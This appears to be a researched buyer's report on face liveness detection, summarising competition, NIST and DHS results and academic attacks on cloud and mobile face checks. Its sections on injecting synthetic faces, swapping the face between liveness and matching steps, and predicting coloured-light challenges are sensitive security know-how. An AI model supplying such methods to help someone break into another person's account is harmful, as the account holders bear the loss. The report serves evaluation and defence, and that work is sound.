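Clarkson University in the US and the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland ran another technology test, the LivDet-Face 2024 competition. *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues) reports results for nine algorithms that judge images, seven that judge videos and one complete device. Entrants could remain anonymous. The image set contained 2,235 genuine pictures and 15,277 fakes of nine kinds, including prints, screens, silicone masks and projected faces.

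In the image category, the algorithms missed between 0.5% and 42% of fakes and rejected between 1.3% and 98% of genuine pictures. The University of Ljubljana's algorithm missed only 5% of fakes, but it was the one that rejected 98% of genuine pictures. Most of the algorithms came from university groups, and the Ljubljana team had trained its own on recordings of 17 people, so the worst figures are poor evidence about commercial products.

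The comparison between the top two entrants is more informative. The organisers ranked entrants by the average of the two error rates, although recent ISO/IEC guidelines had dropped this measure for industry tests.

| | Anonymous winner | ID R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed, all kinds | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Genuine pictures rejected | 1.3% | 10.6% |
| Average, used for the ranking | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Worst result for one kind of fake | 35% | 2.4% |

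The winner accepted more than a third of the faces projected onto a flat surface, while ID R&D's algorithm accepted none. But the winner would reject about 130 of every 10,000 genuine customers, compared with about 1,060 for ID R&D's. ID R&D's would be the better choice for a bank's largest transfers, and the winner might suit a shop's loyalty app. The average doesn't show this tradeoff because it counts a rejected customer and an accepted fake as equally bad.

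An algorithm's overall error rate also depends on the mix of fakes. More than half of the attack images were replays on a screen, so an algorithm that detects those well gets a low overall rate even if it detects masks poorly.

The complete device, from the German vendor Dermalog, combined colour, depth and thermal cameras. It accepted five of 80 fakes (6%): three of the ten high-quality rigid masks and two of the 11 low-quality ones. It rejected none of the 33 genuine attempts, but with so few attempts, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 9%. The extra sensors did not solve the problem of masks in this small test of one device.

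The Center for Identification Technology Research, which also supported LivDet-Face, organised a newer image benchmark with Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that passive liveness detection from Mitek, an identity verification vendor, did well in it. Before giving this much weight, a buyer should ask Mitek how many rivals took part, which fakes the organisers used, and how many genuine users the software rejected at the setting that produced the result.

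### What stored images leave out

Software that does well on stored images may still do badly in a product. NIST's images came from a fixed colour camera, and each showed one cooperative person, roughly centred, with a neutral expression. A customer's phone may have a worse camera, or a better one with a depth sensor, and NIST did not test products that use depth sensors.

A test on stored images also leaves out the app, which controls when to take the picture, how to crop it and whether to ask for another, and which gives the prompts in an active check. The test doesn't cover the network either. NIST's computers passed each file directly to the algorithm, so the test could not show whether an attacker can replace the file on its way to the server. Ngan and colleagues explicitly exclude injection attacks for this reason.

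Working under a DHS contract, Howard and colleagues measured how much the camera, lighting and app affect results for genuine users. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. The researchers ran the pictures through nine unnamed commercial passive systems. The vendors had all set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. The researchers allowed up to 3% and judged each system by its results on the phone where it performed worst.

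Seven of the nine systems stayed below 3% when staff guided the volunteers under office lighting. Four stayed below 3% when the volunteers used an automatic capture app on their own, and only one did in dim light with staff helping again.

Some systems failed more badly than the averages suggest. One rejected almost nobody on any phone under office lighting, but in dim light it rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. Another also rejected almost nobody under office lighting, but with the capture app it rejected 5% to 21% of users, depending on the phone. The app may not be the only cause, because the lights in that part of the study were equally bright but warmer and came more from the front.

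Using a statistical model, Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical system rejecting 1.4% of users under office lighting would reject 2.8% with the app and 5.4% in dim light. They also found that results varied almost as much between phones as between vendors, which is a good reason to be careful with a certificate based on one or two phones.

The study included no attacks, so it does not show whether fakes also get through more easily in dim light. But Howard and colleagues point out an indirect risk. Genuine users vastly outnumber attackers, so an operator who gets many complaints may loosen the threshold for everyone, and the product would then catch fewer fakes even in good light. This seems plausible. AWS's advice to use a lower threshold outdoors is a milder form of this loosening.

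### The Homeland Security tests

DHS has run two rounds of tests, on systems closer to complete products, at a facility in Maryland. The first was called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). Its liveness part, from 2024, covered six active and 15 passive systems, with 661 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Testers also made more than 1,200 presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. They tested the active systems live on iOS and Android phones, but ran the passive ones on samples collected earlier.

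DHS wanted both error rates below 3%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system accepted 88% of screens and printouts, the simplest fakes in the test, though the median rate was 2%. More sophisticated fakes were harder to catch. Of the 12 combinations of active system and phone, ten met the 3% limit for the simplest class of attack, but only six met it for the harder classes.

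The active systems were far worse at letting genuine users in. Their rejection rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, so none met the 3% limit. They rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 but 20% of people aged 46 and over. A bank with many older customers could face pressure to loosen such a check or offer a way around it. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users, although its task was easier because staff had helped take the pictures in good light.

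Two passive systems stopped every attack, but neither met the limit for genuine users on all three phones. ID R&D's missed it on one phone and the other missed it on all three, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

In the second round, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems and set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems, but only one of the 12 passive systems, met at least the threshold for stopping attacks. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the threshold for accepting genuine users, so most were convenient enough but not secure enough by DHS's standard.

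The one exception, from the American vendor Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Joey Pritikin of Paravision said the results showed that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option. They show that one passive system can compete with the active ones, but the other 11 entries are evidence against his general claim. DHS again tested the passive systems on stored samples, while real users operated the active systems, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

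The two rounds also don't establish a trend. Two active systems met the threshold for genuine users in 2025, after none had in 2024, but DHS had raised the limit from 3% to 5%, and the best active system of 2024 would have passed under the new limit. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024. In 2025 it missed 3.3% of attacks and still met all the thresholds, but it would have failed under the old limit. The published figures don't show whether the product got worse or the attacks got harder.

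RIVR, a tougher test than iBeta's, also allows a rough check on an iBeta certificate. IDENTY's kit blocked all 1,500 fakes in iBeta's test. The active system it entered in RIVR also accepted no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But that system rejected 6% of genuine users, far more than the 0.2% that IDENTY reported from the iBeta test. iBeta had tested passive detection, so the two results are not for the same product at the same setting.

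### Anonymous results and self-selected winners

Unlike NIST, DHS replaces vendors' names with codes and lets vendors decide whether to identify themselves. Those that do have mostly done well. Paravision, ID R&D, Idemia and HyperVerge identified themselves after the first round. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that IDENTY, Paravision, Idemia and Aware did so after the second. The vendor whose product accepted 88% of screens and printouts remains unknown and may still be selling it.

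Anonymity probably leads more vendors to take part, which makes the spread of results more representative. But it means buyers can look up only the winners. A buyer can ask a vendor whether it took part and, if so, under which code. A refusal to answer would be a bad sign, though not proof of a bad result.

### Matching, documents and a planned test of deepfakes

Both rounds also tested matching a selfie to the photo on an identity document, a check many services use for enrolment. Matching was much more reliable than liveness detection. In RIVR, ten of 16 systems met every threshold and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. In the first round, however, impostors who shared their target's demographic profile succeeded ten times as often as random ones. A vendor's quoted FMR may therefore understate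 the risk from an attacker who can choose a similar-looking victim.

Checking the document itself was the weakest step. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems met RIVR's security target for rejecting fake documents. If a service accepts a forged document with the attacker's photo, the attacker can enrol with their own live face, and good liveness detection won't help.

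In September 2026, DHS moved to expand RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). These tests are still planned, and the liveness results above come from the 2025 round, so they are not evidence of how products will perform in the new tests. What the new tests can show will depend largely on how DHS delivers the deepfakes. If testers only show them on a screen, the results will extend what is already known about presentation attacks. If they also inject them, DHS could provide the first large government comparison of products against injection attacks, which its published liveness tests have so far left out.

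## Cloud face services tested with synthetic faces

*Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed public test of cloud liveness services against synthetic faces. It tested six vendors' services with fakes made from a single photo of each victim, and every vendor accepted a large share of them. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since. The tests from 2025 and 2026 cover only age checks, one company's account recovery, or face matching without liveness detection.

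### Matching without liveness detection

Some cloud services only measure how alike two faces are, so they have no defence against a good copy. Jia, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Spoofing and Anti-Spoofing with Wax Figure Faces* (2019), using photos of celebrities and their wax figures. They collected 2,300 pairs online, covering 745 people, and ran them through three matching systems at the recommended thresholds.

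Face++, a cloud service, matched 92% of the wax faces to the real celebrity when the two photos came from different occasions, and 96% when the celebrity stood next to the figure in a single picture, in the same light and often with the same expression. VeriLook, a commercial software kit, matched 76% and 88%. The test with photos from different occasions is closer to a real login, where the reference photo comes from another day. VeriLook's lower scores don't mean that it was better at detecting wax, since it also matched fewer pairs of genuine photos and could not identify some wax faces because of poor picture quality or an unusual pose.

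Jia and colleagues set Face++ to a threshold with a false match rate of 0.001%, meaning it would accept about one undisguised stranger in 100,000. At that setting it still accepted more than 90% of wax figures, so a very low false match rate does not show that a service resists fakes. Twenty volunteers also made mistakes, taking 27% of the wax faces for real and 15% of the real faces for wax.

Synthetic faces are much easier to obtain than wax figures, and matching services accept them too. *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (2021) reports that its deepfakes of celebrities fooled recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Naver, a South Korean internet company. In the worst case, a service identified 78% of the fakes as the celebrities they imitated. Celebrity recognition is a one-to-many search rather than a login, but both depend on the same kind of comparison.

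A stricter threshold may not help much. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) generated faces that Amazon Rekognition accepted as the target person in 92.8% of cases at a threshold of 99. On two other collections of photos, the rates were 95% and 97%. AWS recommends a threshold of 99 for law enforcement and 95 for ordinary identity checks. An earlier attack of the same type succeeded in 13.9% of cases at the looser threshold of 90. Kim and colleagues also succeeded in 33% to 89% of cases against open-source systems set to accept one stranger in a million.

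The attack doesn't require a photo of the victim, but it needs the similarity scores, which AWS returns to its business customers. A customer such as a bank can keep them on its own server and show the user only whether the login worked, so an outside attacker wouldn't see the scores.

Much of the recent work on named services likewise covers matching but not liveness detection. Two papers on protecting photos from misuse, *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) and *Flux-Guard* (2026), also ran manipulated faces through commercial matching services. *Flux-Guard* reports high average similarity scores from Face++ and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business, for portraits altered to resemble someone else. An average score doesn't show how many of the portraits would pass, and neither paper set out to test a login. Anyone who buys only matching from a cloud service should assume that it will accept a good synthetic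 face, and look to liveness detection for protection.

### How the 2022 study tested liveness detection

Li and colleagues built a system called LiveBugger to test that protection automatically. They chose six large vendors in the Chinese market, code-named BD, TC, HW, CW, ST and iFT, and tested their services as black boxes. They paid for access, followed the vendors' instructions and used the recommended thresholds. They used one photo of each victim, the least that an attacker could work with. The attacks were injection attacks, in which they sent the fakes straight to the vendors' servers without using a camera.

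The vendors sold four kinds of check:

- A still-image check judges one photo.
- A silent-video check judges a short clip in which the user does nothing in particular.
- A spoken-digit check has the user read out a few random digits.
- A movement check has the user perform random actions such as turning the head, blinking or opening the mouth.

Few vendors offered all four checks. Five had a still-image check, five a silent-video check, four a digit check and three a movement check. A fault in BD's movement check kept that check out of the test.

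For each check, the study measured up to four rates: the share of fakes that passed liveness detection, the share that passed a separate detector of synthetic images and video (which only BD and TC had), the share that matched the victim's reference photo, and the share that passed every step. The last is the overall rate, or the attack success rate for the complete service.

### What passed

Li and colleagues also ran genuine photos and videos through the services. The results for the fakes would be hard to interpret without these baselines, because a good fake could pass both a service that accepts everything and one that accepts only good pictures. The table compares overall pass rates for genuine material and the most successful fakes. HW, which passed 70% of genuine photos, is missing because it had no silent-video check.

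| Vendor | Still image: genuine | Still image: best fakes | Silent video: genuine | Silent video: best fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BD | 68% | 78% | 25% | over 40% |
| TC | 42% | 56% | 72% | over 40% |
| CW | 97% | over 95% | 97% | over 90% |
| iFT | 99% | over 95% | 62% | over 40% |
| ST | not offered | not offered | 62% | over 40% |

CW's silent-video check accepted nearly every video, genuine or fake, so it provided almost no protection. BD's service was more likely to accept the best fakes than genuine videos.

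These services probably rejected real customers less often than the low pass rates for genuine material suggest. The photos came from social media and the videos from a research collection, whereas a vendor's app would guide the user towards good light and a suitable distance. The fakes came from the same sources and had much the same disadvantage, so comparing the pass rates for genuine and fake material is fairer than using either rate alone.

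The silent-video tests used photos of 40 victims. If the outcome depended mainly on the victim, a measured success rate of 40% could reflect a true rate of roughly 25% to 55%. Even at 25%, an attacker with a few stolen photos and a few tries would have a good chance of getting into an account.

These results are also for the best of six methods of making fakes. Some of the other methods never succeeded against some vendors, and the two strongest worked well against different vendors. A vendor that tests against only one kind of synthetic face could therefore measure an error rate of zero and still be highly vulnerable to another kind. ISO/IEC's warning about averages across kinds of attack applies here too.

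Face matching stopped few of the synthetic faces, accepting between 93% and 100% of them in one experiment on BD and TC. This is to be expected after the wax figure results, since synthetic faces are made to look like the victim.

### Detectors that preferred fakes to real people

The separate detectors of synthetic video sometimes worked very well. Nearly all the fakes made with one method passed BD's liveness detection, but its synthetic-video detector then caught every one. BD's and CW's liveness detection accepted another kind of fake about equally often, but BD did far better against it overall because CW had no synthetic-video detector.

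Against a different kind of fake, BD's detector passed about 60% of the fakes but only 37% of genuine videos, so reversing its verdicts would have been more accurate for fakes of this kind. Visual quality did not explain the results either, since the detector caught some convincing fakes and missed some that looked obviously wrong to a person.

A likely reason is that such detectors learn the traces left by the software whose output they were trained on. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites later benchmarks in which detectors lose accuracy on fakes from unfamiliar software or on different kinds of footage. A genuine video with poor light or heavy compression may also contain something that resembles these traces. A product's claim to include deepfake detection therefore means little without error rates for both fakes and genuine users.

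The same services rejected most older kinds of fakes. Li and colleagues submitted replays, which are recordings of a photo or video of the victim, to BD and TC. BD accepted 2.5% of them in the still-image check and 4.9% in the silent-video check, and TC accepted none. These vendors had therefore built reasonable defences against presentation attacks, but their defences against synthetic faces were still inadequate.

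A German vendor, code-named BI in the study, had passed presentation attack tests at levels A and B under ISO/IEC 30107-3. Li and colleagues still fooled its silent-video check with 84% of their fakes and its movement check with 82%. BI's certificate may have been accurate, but it did not cover injection, the type of attack they used.

### Why random digits and movements added little

Random prompts protect well against videos recorded in advance, but they offer less protection against fakes generated after the prompt appears. If a service asks for six random digits, a prerecorded video has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right ones. An attacker who can generate a fake after seeing the digits only needs software that can produce a face appearing to say them.

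The digit check could still have helped if the services had analysed the face and voice together, but most checked them separately. One component judged whether the face looked live, and speech recognition checked whether the audio contained the right digits. The speech check added nothing to the security of the face check, because digits are easy to recognise and synthetic speech is clear. At BD, more than 60% of the best fakes passed the digit check, a higher rate than for its silent-video check.

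TC required the lips to move but not to match the digits, which helped slightly because the lips barely moved in some fakes. Only CW checked whether the lips matched the digits. It rejected every fake whose lips did not match, even though its silent-video check accepted almost anything. When the lips did match, about 60% of the fakes made with one method passed.

Longer codes made no difference because a six-digit code, though harder to guess than a three-digit one, is no harder to read out.

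HW's movement check accepted up to 80% of the fakes. The rate stayed at around 80% whether the service required one movement or four, and the choice of movement hardly affected it. At TC, one kind of fake passed the movement check slightly more often than the silent-video check, which required no action from the user.

Turning the head or looking up often distorts a synthetic face visibly, but the services checked only whether the user had made these movements. None of the six vendors checked whether each frame of a video followed on from the one before, and TC's separate detector missed all the visibly distorted fakes made with one method.

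Firc and colleagues have since shown that random movements can help if software examines the face during them. They built a prototype at Brno University of Technology and recorded 108 live sessions with six people, using two face-swap programs for the attacks. While the person held still, the detector had an 88% chance of scoring a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. The chance rose to 99% when they averaged the scores over the movements, without retraining the detector.

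Prompts to change expression brought no clear improvement. Asking the person to cover part of the face with a hand made the fakes from one of the two programs harder to detect than when the person held still, probably because its makers had prepared for that case. The complete prototype missed 2 of 72 attacks and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions. With only six people, these figures are a rough guide at best, and rejecting one genuine session in nine would be far too many for a bank. But they are a reason to ask vendors of active checks which prompts they have tested against current face-swap software, and whether their systems examine the face during the movement or only check that the movement took place.

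Response time may also help detect attacks. For all six people, the attack sessions took longer to meet the prototype's requirements, typically by about a second. Response time alone separated attacks from genuine sessions only moderately well. Part of the delay came from the particular computer and software, so faster hardware may shrink it.

### Checking the features that vendors advertised

Li and colleagues first read each vendor's public documentation to see which defences it claimed. They then checked three of these defences from outside by sending pairs of video sets that differed in only one respect to the service and comparing the pass rates.

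All six vendors accepted videos with scrambled frames about as often as the same videos in their normal order, so none had an effective check that a video was continuous. A comparison of normal and replayed videos showed that every vendor had a working defence against replays.

The lip-reading tests used three sets of videos: some in which the lips matched the sound, some in which they did not, and some with sound but no lip movement. BD claimed that its digit check supported lip-reading, but it accepted even the videos with no lip movement.

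This is a good model for an audit because it needs no access to the vendor's code and gives a clear answer about a specific claim. However, each probe used only a few videos, which is enough to reveal that a feature is missing, as in BD's case, but not to measure how well a working feature performs. The probes also don't show why BD's feature was missing. The vendor may have switched it off because it rejected too many genuine users, or the documentation may have described a different version.

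### Differences by sex and skin colour

Li and colleagues also compared how often genuine videos of different groups passed the silent-video checks at BD and TC. They sampled 100 videos per group, with the same mix of recording conditions for both groups in each pair.

| Genuine videos of | Passed liveness detection at BD | Passed liveness detection at TC |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 96% | 78% |
| Men | 74% | 46% |
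| White people | 89% | 67% |
| People of colour | 82% | 43% |

Both services wrongly rejected more men than women, and more people of colour than white people. The gaps were large at TC, where more than half of the genuine videos of men and of people of colour failed.

BD's separate detector of synthetic video showed a partly opposite bias, passing 72% of the videos of people of colour and 58% of those of white people. As a result, videos of people of colour passed BD's complete check more often, at 63% compared with 55%. A vendor could publish equal pass rates for the whole service even if two of its components had biases that cancelled out, and an update to either component could make the whole service biased again.

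This experiment used only genuine videos, so the gaps directly show only that some groups would have more trouble logging in. The study also treats the gaps as a security risk for the groups that pass more easily. That may be right, but the results only suggest that fakes of people in those groups would pass more easily too.

### From the vendors' services to their customers' apps

A weakness in a cloud service can affect every app that uses it. Li and colleagues tested four apps that the vendors named as customers: an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's public services card. Each had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. Five volunteers per app registered their own accounts and consented to the attacks, and all four apps accepted the fakes. The apps' own security measures evidently did not make up for the service's weakness, though the sample is too small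 to estimate a success rate.

Services outside China were also vulnerable. Besides the German service, a French still-image check accepted 90% of the fakes and a Korean one 52%. Of four demonstration apps, one from a Lithuanian vendor and three from Chinese vendors, only one of the Chinese apps resisted the fakes. The other three accepted more than 60% of them. The successful app checked whether the video was continuous, which hints that this defence is useful. But it succeeded only narrowly. The researchers lowered its confidence that a video was fake from 0.99 to around 0.5, the threshold for accepting the video.

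The vendors confirmed the findings, and one announced a project on deepfake detection, according to Penn State's *Deepfakes expose vulnerabilities in certain facial recognition technology*. The study recommends abandoning still-image checks, matching the lips to the voice in digit checks, and choosing movements that are hard to synthesise. It doesn't include a retest, so it doesn't show whether the vendors fixed anything.

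### Later tests, and how far they go

The closest later test is *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026), which examined the companies that verify ages for adult websites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. Ten of them estimate age from a selfie. Like a bank's face check, these services must establish that a live person is at the camera, but they have no enrolled face to match.

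Live face swaps got past eight of the ten services. Three accepted the fake when the researchers showed it to the camera on a screen. The other five accepted it only when the researchers injected the images into the device in place of the camera's output. Most of these services had some defence against screens but much less against injection, the same pattern that Li and colleagues had found in China four years earlier.

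The study counted a service as beaten if a fake got through at least once in three attempts, so the eight successes do not mean that fakes passed 80% of the time. A service that accepts one fake in three would probably count the same as one that accepts them all. Ordinary recorded videos of adults also passed at eight of the ten services, which did not detect that the images weren't coming from a camera. This suggests that the failure often had little to do with recognising synthetic faces.

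Prompts were again a weak defence. One service required the user to turn their head and three required a change of expression, and all four accepted the face swaps. The expression prompts never varied, so an attacker could prepare for them. Two other services flashed random colours on the screen, a defence similar to the coloured lights in AWS's check. One accepted none of the face swaps, but the other accepted an injected one. These results are mildly encouraging for the method, but a buyer can infer little from them about AWS's version.

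These results also may not apply to banks, because a bank loses money when an attacker gets in and may therefore choose a better service or a stricter setting of the same one. A website that is legally required to have some age check, but wants to keep its visitors, has little reason to pay for a strict one.

The most recent named example is Google, which introduced selfie video on 23 July 2026 as a way for people to regain access to their personal accounts. The user records a video while following prompts to move their head, and Google may later compare a new recording with it. Google says several layers of security help prevent impersonation with fake photos, videos and deepfakes.

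In *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* (Khambholia, 2026), a tester at Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, used a live face swap to try to enrol on an account the company owned. Both attempts succeeded, but they used one laptop and one account, and two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. Khambholia notes that the test did not involve taking over anyone's account and that Google may apply other checks during account recovery. Reality Defender profits from alarm about deepfakes, but its narrow claim is credible. A person responding live to the prompts passed the check with someone else's face swapped over their own, as the 2022 study would lead one to expect.

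Buyers can also add a separate deepfake detector to a liveness service. *VendorBench-100* (2026) tested five commercial detectors, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open-source detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial detectors did best as a group. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) found large differences between commercial tools, including one from Incode designed mainly for identity verification. Both benchmarks used collected files, so they didn't test the live prompts, the app or the route from the camera. They are useful for choosing between detectors, but they can't show how often an attacker would get through a login.

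One comparison published since the 2022 study names the large Chinese vendors. *CLIPC8* (2023) tested their liveness algorithms on five public collections of genuine and fake faces. SenseTime and Megvii did better overall than Tencent and CloudWalk, though no vendor was best on all five. The ranking deserves some scepticism because the paper was written to present a rival algorithm, which came first on every collection. The paper is also three years old.

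### What is known about today's services

None of this work repeats the 2022 study on several vendors' current liveness services, with the same synthetic faces and a baseline of genuine users. In October 2026, Firc and colleagues still cited Li and colleagues as evidence that attackers could beat the movement checks of commercial cloud services.

The old figures are a poor estimate of how the six Chinese services perform now, and the services could be either harder or easier to fool than they were. The vendors have had four years to add the missing checks, and at least one said it would work on them. Over the same period, face-swap software has become better and much easier to use. Firc and colleagues describe attacks that need only one public photo and a consumer graphics card.

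The study provides even less evidence about Amazon and Microsoft, whose services it did not test. Li and colleagues note that neither Amazon Rekognition nor Microsoft's face service offered liveness detection when earlier researchers tested them. Both companies now sell it and, in their documentation, advise developers about injection.

Their advice is useful, but it does not measure how well the services work. At 90, the strictest liveness threshold that AWS suggests, its service might stop nearly all current face swaps or only half of them, and it might reject 1% of genuine users or 10%. A bank considering either service would need both rates, measured at the setting it plans to use and with synthetic faces from current software, some injected and some shown on a screen. If the vendor cannot supply these rates, the bank can commission a test of its own app, much as Li and colleagues did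 with volunteers' accounts.

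## Weak points between the camera and the server

Li and colleagues sent their fakes straight to the vendors' servers. In a real service, an app on the customer's phone sits between the camera and the server, and the server receives only what the app sends. An attacker who controls the phone can therefore bypass a good liveness model. If the server accepts a message from the phone that the check succeeded, the attacker can send that message without ever showing the model a fake, so even a model that caught 999 of every 1,000 fakes would give little protection.

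Instead of sending a false verdict in this way, attackers can send false images, as in the injection attack described earlier, but the images still have to get past whatever liveness detection the server runs. Neither attack requires the victim's phone. Many services let customers verify themselves from any device, so attackers can alter the software on their own phones and claim to be the victim.

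### What each design has to trust

The damage an attacker can do by controlling the phone depends on which decisions the product makes there and which it makes on the server. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examines apps that capture the face on the phone and match it on a server. The table compares the main ways of dividing the work between the two.

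| Design | What the server receives | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's own face unlock decides | A signed confirmation | The phone's protected chip, its camera and whoever enrolled the face |
| The app decides | A verdict, perhaps with a photo | The app and the phone's whole operating system |
| The server decides | Pictures or video | That the images came from the camera during this attempt |
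| App and server share the work | Images and the result of the app's own check | That the images are genuine and show the face that the app checked |

When a user registers with face unlock, the phone creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The server stores the public key, and the private key stays in the phone's protected hardware, which uses it only after a successful face match. This works well for repeat logins, but it shows only that the user's face matches one enrolled on that phone, so a bank can't use it to confirm that a new customer is the person on an identity card.

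The weakest design is one where the app decides whether the face check passes, because whoever controls the phone can change the result. If the server decides, an attacker can no longer forge the result, but the images it receives may still be fake.

Zhang and colleagues note that sending every image to a server for checking also takes a lot of computing power and raises privacy concerns. Most software kits therefore run a first liveness check on the phone to filter out attempts that obviously don't come from a live person. This is sensible as long as the server then makes its own check, but in some products the server didn't.

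### Design faults in popular apps

Zhang and colleagues downloaded 43,422 Android apps from Google Play and Xiaomi's app store in May 2021. An automated search found 2,213 that appeared to split face checks between phone and server, with an average of 38 million downloads. These apps made up 6.9% of the apps from Xiaomi's store but 0.6% of those from Google Play.

About 95% of these apps used at least one of 14 leading software kits, so the researchers focused on the kits. They examined more than 80 apps and found every one vulnerable to at least one of four kinds of attack. They reported detailed results for 12 well-known apps, each using a different kit.

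| Design fault | Consequence | Apps affected, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| The server relies on the phone's liveness result | An attacker can skip the check | 1 |
| The server does not tie the face that passed liveness detection to the face it matches | An attacker can pass liveness detection in person and submit the victim's photo for matching | At least 8 |
| The server does not enforce the type of check it asked for | An attacker can switch to an easier one | 4 |
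| The app cannot establish that images come from the camera | An attacker can inject a video of the victim | 12, given a good enough video |

The last row makes the headline result less striking, because few phones at the time could prove where an image came from, so almost any app would have failed on that point. The result for swapped faces reflects worse on the vendors, who could have prevented it with better design. AWS warns against this mistake when it tells customers to match the same frame that passed the liveness check.

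Pingan Jinguanjia, a Chinese insurance app, made users follow random instructions, a check the researchers considered highly effective. But the server ran only a passive check on a single picture, and didn't make sure that the picture showed the person who had followed the instructions. The app of USAA, an American financial company, asked members to blink, but the server did no liveness detection of its own.

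ZenGo, a cryptocurrency wallet that used FaceTec's kit, did better. It encrypted the uploaded data and checked it on the server, which made it hard to skip the liveness check or swap the face, but it was still vulnerable to injected video. A vendor can fix the faults in its own protocol, but it can't fully prevent video injection in software.

These results describe versions from 2021. The researchers attacked only their own test accounts and reported every fault, and all 12 vendors had fixed the reported faults by the time the study came out. The researchers chose the apps to represent the main kits, so "every app" means the 12 tested and is not an estimate for all apps with a face check. The study is good evidence that popularity did not guarantee sound design, since the 12 included WeChat and Alipay, two of the most widely used apps in China.

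### Three repairs at WeChat

WeChat's case shows why it is worth asking further questions when a vendor says it has fixed a flaw. Its app originally ran a strong liveness check on the phone, combining movements with coloured light, but the server's check was weak. Zhang and colleagues could pass the phone's check with their own faces and then have the server match someone else's.

WeChat responded by having the app upload a video as well, and the server checked that the video and the pictures showed the same face. But the server didn't check whether the person in the video was live, so the researchers got through again. WeChat then added a strong server-side liveness check based on random coloured lights. The researchers got through a third time by using a modified app to make the lights predictable.

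After WeChat fixed that fault too and began looking for abnormal requests, the researchers found its check very hard to attack. They thought an attack was still possible in theory, because the app runs on phones that WeChat doesn't control. The stronger server check also raised WeChat's costs considerably, since it has to run a liveness model for a huge number of users.

The first two repairs each stopped the reported attack but left a closely related one open. When a vendor says it has fixed a flaw, a buyer should therefore ask who tested the repair and whether they tried attacks other than the original. Alibaba, Baidu and FaceTec invited Zhang and colleagues back to retest their products, which is a good sign.

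### How one kit's fault spreads

In *Living a Lie* (2024), Wang, Luo and Lau analysed 18 mobile face recognition kits and found security problems in more than half, mostly related to liveness detection. An attacker could exploit these problems cheaply and without a synthetic face.

They also scanned 18,096 apps from one app store and found 802 that contained a kit they recognised, with more than 100 million downloads in total. About 40% of these 802 apps, or roughly 320, were affected. That is less than 2% of all the apps scanned, but the scan would have missed apps that used an unfamiliar kit or their own face check.

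The count of 320 is probably rough, because an app can contain a face kit without using it for security. When Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 of their own detected apps by hand, they found five that used face software only for things like photo effects. An app may also ask for a password or a code sent by text message, in which case fooling a weak face check wouldn't be enough to get in.

Still, both studies found serious faults in widely used kits. The faults were in how the parts worked together, so tests of liveness models on stored images can't reveal them. An app's developer may also know very little about these faults, because the developer buys the kit to avoid building a face check and may not have anyone who could tell whether the server links the two faces.

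### The 2025 flaw in Microsoft's face service

The server needs protection as well. In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a critical vulnerability in its Azure AI Face service, CVE-2025-21415. Microsoft's entry, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), describes it as an "authentication bypass by spoofing". Someone who already had authorised access could use it to gain higher privileges over a network.

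Microsoft rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.9 out of 10. NIST rated it at 8.8 because, unlike Microsoft, it did not think the damage could extend beyond the vulnerable component. Both considered the attack simple and assumed that it required only limited access and did not depend on a victim's mistake.

Customers did not need to do anything because Microsoft runs the service on its own servers and had fully mitigated the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Azure AI Face Service Vulnerability* (2025). The article also reported that Microsoft knew of code demonstrating an attack. Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited the flaw, according to MSSP Alert's *Microsoft Patches Critical Azure AI Face Security Bug*.

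"Spoofing" is a standard category for software that accepts a false claim of identity, which need not involve a face and could be a forged network address. MSSP Alert noted that it was unclear whether deepfakes played any part. The flaw is therefore not evidence that Microsoft's liveness detection failed. It does show how much a cloud customer depends on the vendor, since a bank using the service could neither have found the flaw in its own tests nor have repaired it.

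### Cases confirmed by police and courts

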